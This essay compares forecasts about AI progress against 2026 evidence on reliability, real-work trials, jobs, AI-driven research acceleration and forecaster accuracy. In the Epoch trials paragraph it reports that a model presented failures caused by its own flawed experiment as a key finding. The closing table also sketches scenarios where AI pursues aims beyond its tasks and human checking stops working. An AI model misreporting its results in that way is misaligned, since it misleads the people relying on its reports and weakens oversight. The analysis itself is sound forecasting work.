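These results should move people towards the *AI 2027* team's view of how fast AI improves at research that is easy to check. The team's members had only barely accepted the forecasts for 2029, because they thought strong AGI by 2027 was plausible, so they were less wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that they would have given results like these a 20 percent chance by the end of 2026, and that Narayanan and Kapoor would have given 5 percent. The results would then multiply the odds in favor of the *AI 2027* view by four. The results should move people much less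 on how soon AI will change hospitals or factories, because the delays there come after the discovery.

### Reliability and real work

Narayanan's main new evidence for continuity was about reliability. His team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but Narayanan found that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His measures covered whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, can tell whether it succeeded, and fails in ways people can repair.

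Accuracy alone doesn't show some of these differences. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 percent of tasks. One always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a company can safely give it those. The other has a 70 percent chance of success on every task. A company could hardly let it do anything important unsupervised, because it would get the same task right five times in a row only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

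Narayanan's figures are good evidence that better models do not quickly become dependable replacements for workers. They are weaker evidence against a sudden acceleration in AI research, where programs can test many attempts and discard the failures. OpenAI's mathematics model, for example, was useful even though it made no progress on most of its problems. Narayanan also spoke in July, so his figures leave out the models released in the autumn.

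Epoch AI gave six newer models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that in October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

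*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which again no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that benchmarks can miss much of what a job requires. But if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points within weeks while OpenAI's did not change.

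The finding that AI failed every task is weaker than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task that a model learns to do, models will always fail all the tasks that are left.

Steady improvement can also produce sudden automation. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65 percent, the model meets all ten about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent, this rises to about 14 percent, and at 95 percent, to about 60 percent. Real requirements are not independent, but a manager who cares only about finished work would see little change for a long time and then a large one. The Epoch results therefore support the normal-technology view's account of 2026 more than its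 forecast for 2030.

### Jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else probably contributed too.

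Narayanan argues that demand for work often grows when the work gets cheaper. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to matching them almost a decade ago. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at companies that blamed layoffs on AI, and found that every one was under financial pressure. These are failures of earlier predictions, but they come from a period when AI could do only part of each job.

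This evidence does little to settle the argument about superintelligence, because both sides expected most people to keep their jobs until strong AGI. It matters more for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because gradual replacement would probably reduce hiring before it reduced headcounts. The American and French studies fit that pattern, but they also fit an ordinary period of adjustment in which young workers eventually find other careers.

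AI adoption is growing quickly by some measures. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled. This counts slightly against the slowest forecasts of diffusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to try AI long before organizations reorganize around it.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the research were being automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, while about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The bottleneck formula would predict this result if AI had sped up only part of the work.

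Less than two months later, by contrast, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and that he did not claim this process runs by itself.

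The two statements may be compatible. AI can help with many steps without making the whole process much faster, and four releases in five weeks may be four versions of one advance. The work may also have sped up after the safety report. An executive has a reason to make his laboratory sound impressive, and a company has a reason to leave a dangerous acceleration out of a safety document. The report is more specific, so it probably deserves more weight, but Kavukcuoglu's remark is still weak evidence for a break.

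The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and they guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

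If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Under the bottleneck formula, that requires AI to be speeding up at least 44 percent of the work (1 − 1/1.8). If AI sped up only coding, which Narayanan puts at a third of a software engineer's job, the gain could not exceed a factor of 1.5. So either AI can speed up a larger share of AI research than of ordinary software engineering, or it is already helping with more than code. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the true factor could be below 1.5.

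The estimate has other weaknesses. It relies largely on a benchmark index, and when METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

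A single doubling is compatible with either view. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at that rate. If the pace doubles every year, to 4, 8 and then 16 times the old rate, those three years will bring 28 years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. The word "naive" matters because nobody has yet measured a second doubling.

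### How the tournament's forecasters did

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had on average given a 24.6 percent chance to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 9.7 percent.

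| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but this exaggerates the evidence because all four results depended on language models improving quickly. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

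Both groups were too optimistic about carbon capture and the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not always too cautious about technology. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The superforecasters' doubts about how fast AI will improve should therefore count for less than they did in 2022. But accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Someone can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be right that extinction is unlikely. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

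### Whether the camps have moved

The *AI 2027* team has lengthened its forecasts after disappointing news and shortened them after impressive news, so it is at least responding to evidence. By the time of the joint essay, its three members had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years since the scenario came out in April 2025. A year later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings put events several months ahead of the scenario and had moved many people towards shorter timelines.

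Narayanan and Kapoor now give self-improvement a larger role, but their conclusion has changed less. They had already conceded, in a passage that the joint essay quotes, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. So METR's estimate should make them somewhat less confident, though AI that doubles the pace of research is still far from AI that does all of it.

Most of these forecasts were irrelevant to critics who put present harms first. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejects the label itself, and no benchmark score can show whether people ought to treat a technology as normal.

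### Observations that would separate the views

Both sides in the joint essay said they were working on measures to distinguish their two futures early. The 2023 search for cruxes found few measures that would settle much by 2030, so it makes sense to watch several at once. Most entries below are inferred from each view's account of how AI causes change, not taken from published forecasts. The first column of expectations combines the *AI 2027* scenario with the doom view, both of which assume rapid self-improvement.

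| What to watch | Rapid self-improvement | Normal technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research in 2027 and 2028 | Keeps rising well beyond twice the old rate | Levels off, or rises only with more chips and people | Could go either way |
| Strong AGI by 2035 | More likely than not, built mostly in the laboratory | No; if someone deploys it, the view has failed | Not required |
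| Discoveries that need experiments | AI finds ways around most of the delays | Trials and laboratory work still set the pace | Could go either way |
| AI systems' aims | More capable models increasingly pursue aims that outlast their tasks | Faults persist, but limits on access contain them | People lose influence even if AI does what its owners ask |
| Human checking of AI decisions | Stops working as AI surpasses the people checking | Becomes a growing share of people's jobs | Shrinks, because careful companies lose business |
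| Labor's share of income | May change little until a sudden break | Changes slowly as people move to new work | Falls for years, even while output grows |
| Governments whose revenue comes mostly from AI | Matter little if superintelligence arrives first | Still answer to voters and enforce limits on AI | Spend less on citizens and ignore protests more easily |
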